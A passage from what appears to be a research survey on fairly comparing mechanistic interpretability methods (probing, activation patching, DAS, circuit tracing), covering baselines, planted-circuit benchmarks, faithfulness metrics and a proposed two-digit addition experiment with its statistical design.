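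A fair comparison also needs edits of similar strength. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* compared patching one place with patching two at once. At first, in 105 of 185 runs, the joint patches seemed worse than the single patches at revealing at least one difference between hypotheses. The single patches went up to 50% beyond the replacement activation, and equally far in the opposite direction, while the joint patches stopped at the replacement. With matched ranges, the count fell to 9.

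*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured a similar effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A compressed version with half the hidden units gave the same prediction as the original 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Scores from weak edits therefore can't be compared with scores from strong ones. For the same reason, Feucht and colleagues' success in steering at ten times the normal distance doesn't justify preferring their probes to ones tested at normal strength.

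Probes and DAS also have the advantage of supervision. Their training data includes the correct value of the variable for every sum, while a transcoder learns from text without labels. This may explain part of DAS's lead over sparse features on the benchmark. A fairer test would let the tracing team use the same labelled sums to choose its features, and add a separate round in which no team is given the variable.

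The rival method should also be set up as carefully as the method being tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses classifiers that pooled sparse features over several tokens and seemed to outperform ordinary probes. Their advantage shrank when the ordinary probes could pool information too. The survey recommends using the same model, layer, data split, and limits on labels and tuning for each method.

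Without a limit on tuning, a method can score higher just because researchers tried more settings. Suppose an edit works 50% of the time at each of 32 layers, and a researcher tests every layer on 100 different pairs. The best layer will typically succeed about 60% of the time by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the layer on validation sums and test only that layer on the final set.

Computing and human time are hard to equalise because methods require them at different stages. A transcoder may need hundreds of hours of training, but researchers can then use it for many questions. A fair report therefore gives the computing and human time needed for the initial setup and for each further question. If labelling a feature takes two minutes, labelling a graph with 200 features takes nearly seven hours. The people labelling the graph should not know which algorithm the organisers expect.

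| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Sums labelled with a named quantity | A direction that reads the quantity | One run per sum and a quick fit | Finding a quantity that the network doesn't use |
| Activation patching | Matched pairs of sums | The effect of each place | Three runs to test one place | Missing backups and anything the two sums share |
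| DAS | Matched pairs and the answers a hypothesis predicts | A subspace for one variable | Training for each layer and variable | Forcing the answer through a dormant pathway |
| Circuit tracing | A transcoder and one prompt | A graph of features | Training the transcoder and labelling features | Mistaking the transcoder's way of dividing things up for the network's |

Activation patching takes three runs to test the first location, which matches the count by Bayat Makou and colleagues. Each further location tested on the same pair of inputs takes only one more run.

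### Baselines and chance

Suppose patching and tracing each select 28 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B, the same number as in the group of addition neurons found earlier. If both choices were random, each neuron in one set would have a 28/14,336 chance of being in the other. The expected overlap is

28 × 28 / 14,336 ≈ 0.05 neurons.

Two random sets have about a 5% chance of sharing at least one neuron and about a 1 in 700 chance of sharing two or more. But this baseline is too easy to beat if both methods favour very active neurons. If each method chose at random from the 300 most active neurons, they would share 2.6 on average. The random sets should therefore match the methods' sets in activity as well as size.

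Directions need similar baselines. A random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has about √(16/4,096), or 0.06, of its length within a given 16-dimensional subspace, so Feucht and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 looks demanding. For edits, the random directions should produce changes of the same length as the real ones, as Dalton's did.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* used a tenfold difference in visibility as one of its criteria, but the best 5% of random directions came close to or exceeded this in many runs. The paper therefore also compared its proposed interaction with 200 random directions in each run. The interaction beat 95% of them in 180 of 185 runs, which is stronger evidence than passing a fixed threshold.

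Untrained networks, which serve as a control for probes, are useful for the other methods too. Repeating the training from different random starting weights shows how much a result depends on those weights. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), recent research found that random sparse autoencoders matched trained ones on some tests of probing and editing. A tracing team should therefore also submit features from a randomised transcoder. If those features predict the answers as well as the trained ones do, the trained features' success is weak evidence that training the transcoder found the network's own variables.

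### Reference answers and planted algorithms

If researchers find a circuit by patching and then use it to judge all three methods, patching will tend to score best, even if the circuit omits something that only a probe or traced graph could reveal. Checking the circuit by patching again doesn't remove this circularity.

To avoid it, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with known circuits. For most of them, they started with a program and used a tool called Tracr to translate it into transformer weights. These weights are mostly zero and look very different from those of a trained network. So the researchers trained a new network to carry out the same program, with three requirements:

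1. It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. When a component assigned to a variable receives its activation from another input, the answer changes as it would in the program.
3. When a component with no assigned role receives such an activation, the answer stays the same.

The researchers added the third requirement to an existing training method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until the networks met the second and third requirements on all validation inputs.

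Tests on these networks can reveal differences between methods that tests on hand-found circuits could not. On these networks, ACDC, which searches for a circuit by removing connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison based partly on hand-found circuits had found the two about equally good.

But planted circuits introduce biases too. The gradients in these networks were very small, which may explain why ordinary attribution patching did badly. The second and third requirements also train the network to respond well to the kind of swap that patching and DAS use. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the circuit affected the answer when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them. They left out sparse autoencoders because the networks had too few features for a meaningful test.

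Writing the weights directly avoids training the network on swaps. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this for 13 algorithmic tasks, including addition. All 26 networks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote were perfect on 2,000 new examples. For every task, a fresh session could rebuild a perfect network from a description of at most 200 words, so the descriptions evidently contained the essential algorithm.

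Such networks can be too simple for this purpose. The smallest perfect ones from Opus had a median of 166 parameters, which leaves almost nothing for a transcoder to separate. The less compressed ones by Claude Haiku 5.5, with a median of 100,000, might make better tests. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a transformer with five parameters that added ten-digit numbers correctly in all 10,010 tests. It computes the carry only when it reads back digits it has already written, so it would be useless for testing whether a method can find a carry before the answer begins. The transformer was an entry in a challenge that Papailiopoulos maintains. The challenge has separate categories for hand-coded and trained adders, so it could supply both kinds for the same task.

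### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Even with a known circuit, researchers need a score that ranks the better of two candidate circuits higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on ten of Gupta and colleagues' networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models, including Greater-Than. They compared circuits of equal size. They used one set of 100 prompts to measure faithfulness, or how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They used another 100 prompts to measure how often the circuit and the full model gave the same answer, including wrong answers. For Greater-Than, they instead checked whether the circuit gave a valid year.

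They first made candidates without a search, by swapping part of a known circuit, from one connection up to 75% of it, for connections outside it. In one task they swapped attention heads instead. They repeated each swap with 30 random seeds. When activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, the candidate with worse answers had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4–7.8% of pairs on the language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the planted ones. Sometimes a candidate scored higher than the planted circuit while reproducing fewer of the model's answers.

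Then they ran four search methods with 30 seeds each. For the language-model tasks, the table shows how often the worse of two circuits found by the same method had the higher faithfulness score. The columns give the replacement used to measure faithfulness, but they always measured answers using activations from other prompts.

| Search method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
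| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradient | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Removing connections one at a time (ACDC) | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Trained switch for each connection | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Many of the errors in the first column made little difference. On average, the favoured circuit matched the model's answers 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often than the other circuit. With 100 independent prompts, an agreement rate of 98% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. Using the same prompts for both circuits reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

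Geng and colleagues ran a more convincing follow-up experiment on 100 reversals that appeared on both sets of prompts and had an average loss of 3.4 points. They restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination gave the better circuit higher faithfulness on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough. This suggests that a circuit with the right components can still lose faithfulness because the replacements disturb its inputs.

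The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute. Geng and colleagues point out that matching answers doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right mechanism. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched the model on only 34% of prompts, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did slightly better on average. If the published circuit were the reference, these alternatives would score lower for differing from it.

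The study also shows why circuit size needs a precise definition. One planted circuit has 30 connections in its published graph, but to reproduce what its components do, Geng and colleagues had to keep all of the components' outgoing connections, which brought the total to 587. A rival circuit with 100 connections would therefore be too large if size is based on the published graph, but too small if it is based on the full count.

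### A proposed experiment on two-digit addition

The design below is a proposal with no results yet. It uses Llama-3.1-8B and two planted networks with the same architecture. One planted network does column addition, with separate components for the units digit, the carry and the tens digit. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides addition into similar subtasks for each digit.

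The other planted network has no carry. It rounds each operand to the nearest multiple of 5, adds the results, and outputs the number within 4 of this estimate that has the right last digit. For 27+64, the estimate is 25+65=90 and the last digit is 1, so the answer is 91. Both networks should also learn subtraction and comparison, to give a transcoder more features to find. The organisers don't tell the teams which network is which. A hand-written column adder can be used to check whether training with swaps has favoured patching and DAS.

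There are 5,050 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, counting 27+64 and 64+27 as one sum. The organisers put 2,020 in the training set, 1,010 in the validation set and 2,020 in the test set. They set aside the sums Llama gets wrong, about 5%, for a separate test. From the remaining test sums they form 600 matched pairs, using each sum only once. In each pair, one sum has a carry and the other doesn't, and the competing hypotheses predict different answers, as they do for 27+64 and 31+42.

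In a discovery round, each team studies the planted networks before receiving any labels and lists the quantities it thinks the networks compute. The organisers then compare the lists with the planted algorithms. This gives circuit tracing a chance to show its main advantage, which is finding quantities without labels.

For the editing round, the organisers then name two variables, the units digit and the carry, and release labels for the training and validation sums. For each variable, a team submits one layer, one token position and at most 16 vectors. Its edit may add any combination of these vectors to the residual stream at that layer and position, following a rule the team fixed beforehand. The total change may not be longer than the difference between the two original activations.

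| Entry | The 16 vectors | The edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Directions from ridge or logistic probes | Replaces the original sum's probe readings with the other sum's |
| Activation patching | Output vectors of the neurons with the largest effects | Copies those neurons' activations |
| DAS | A basis for the trained subspace | Swaps the part of the activation in that subspace |
| Circuit tracing | Decoder vectors of features from a per-layer transcoder | Copies those features' activations |

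All teams get the same limits on computing, tuning and human labelling. These limits exclude the resources used to train the transcoder, which the organisers report separately. The one-layer rule excludes cross-layer transcoders, so they need a separate entry with a different control.

The organisers run every edit on the same 600 pairs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. For comparison, they also test random vectors that produce changes of equal length, and random neurons or features of similar activity. As a positive control, at each submitted place they copy in the whole activation from the other sum in the pair. If this produces the other sum's answer in fewer than 90% of pairs, they can't interpret a failed edit there. In a separate test, each team predicts Llama's wrong answers.

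**Sample size.** If an edit works in a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.6 and n = 600, this is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same pairs gives a more precise result than comparing their separate averages. Suppose both edits work on 45% of pairs, only DAS's works on 15%, and only the probe's works on 8%. DAS then leads by 60% to 53%, and the standard error of the difference is

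√[(0.15 + 0.08 − 0.07²)/600] ≈ 0.019.

Comparing each of the four entries with the others on two variables takes 12 comparisons. Asiaee suggests dividing the allowed error probability by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.4% per comparison. The interval for DAS's lead is then 7 points plus or minus about 5.5, which excludes zero. If each method had used different pairs, the margin of error would be about 8.2 points and the result would be inconclusive.

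These calculations assume that the organisers wait until all 600 pairs have run. If they want to stop as soon as the result looks clear, they need wider intervals. In Asiaee's simplest version, the 95% margin for one accuracy score at 600 pairs rises from 5.5 points with a fixed sample size to 11.9 points if they can check after every pair. He also describes a method that adapts to the variation in the data, which needed 10–30 times fewer runs in many of his tests.

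The organisers should train each planted network, probe, DAS subspace and transcoder with several random seeds and report the variation between seeds separately. Testing on more sums can't show whether a result depends on one training run.

**Rules for the verdict.** The organisers publish these before the test:

- An edit passes if it produces the predicted answer at least 20 points more often than its best random control, with the whole corrected interval above 20. It fails if the whole interval is below 20. Otherwise it is undecided.
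- Two methods agree about a variable in Llama if both edits pass or both fail. A failure counts only if the same method found that variable in the planted column adder.
- They disagree if one passes, the other has a failure that counts, and the interval for the difference between them excludes zero.
- Every other outcome is no result, including a failed positive control.

For example, if all four methods can change the carry in the planted column adder but none can in Llama, the results indicate that 16 directions at the tested places don't control a carry in Llama. Llama might still spread the carry over more directions or several tokens.

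A fair comparison needs to allow for "no result". *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* registered its criteria before using 24 new prompts to test whether one attention head changes another's effect. The interaction was small enough to meet both size criteria in all eight sentence templates. It was clearly above numerical noise in all 281 usable runs on the published circuit, but in only 111 of 268 runs on control heads. The paper therefore called the comparison with the controls unresolved, even though the median interaction was about 50 times larger in the published circuit.
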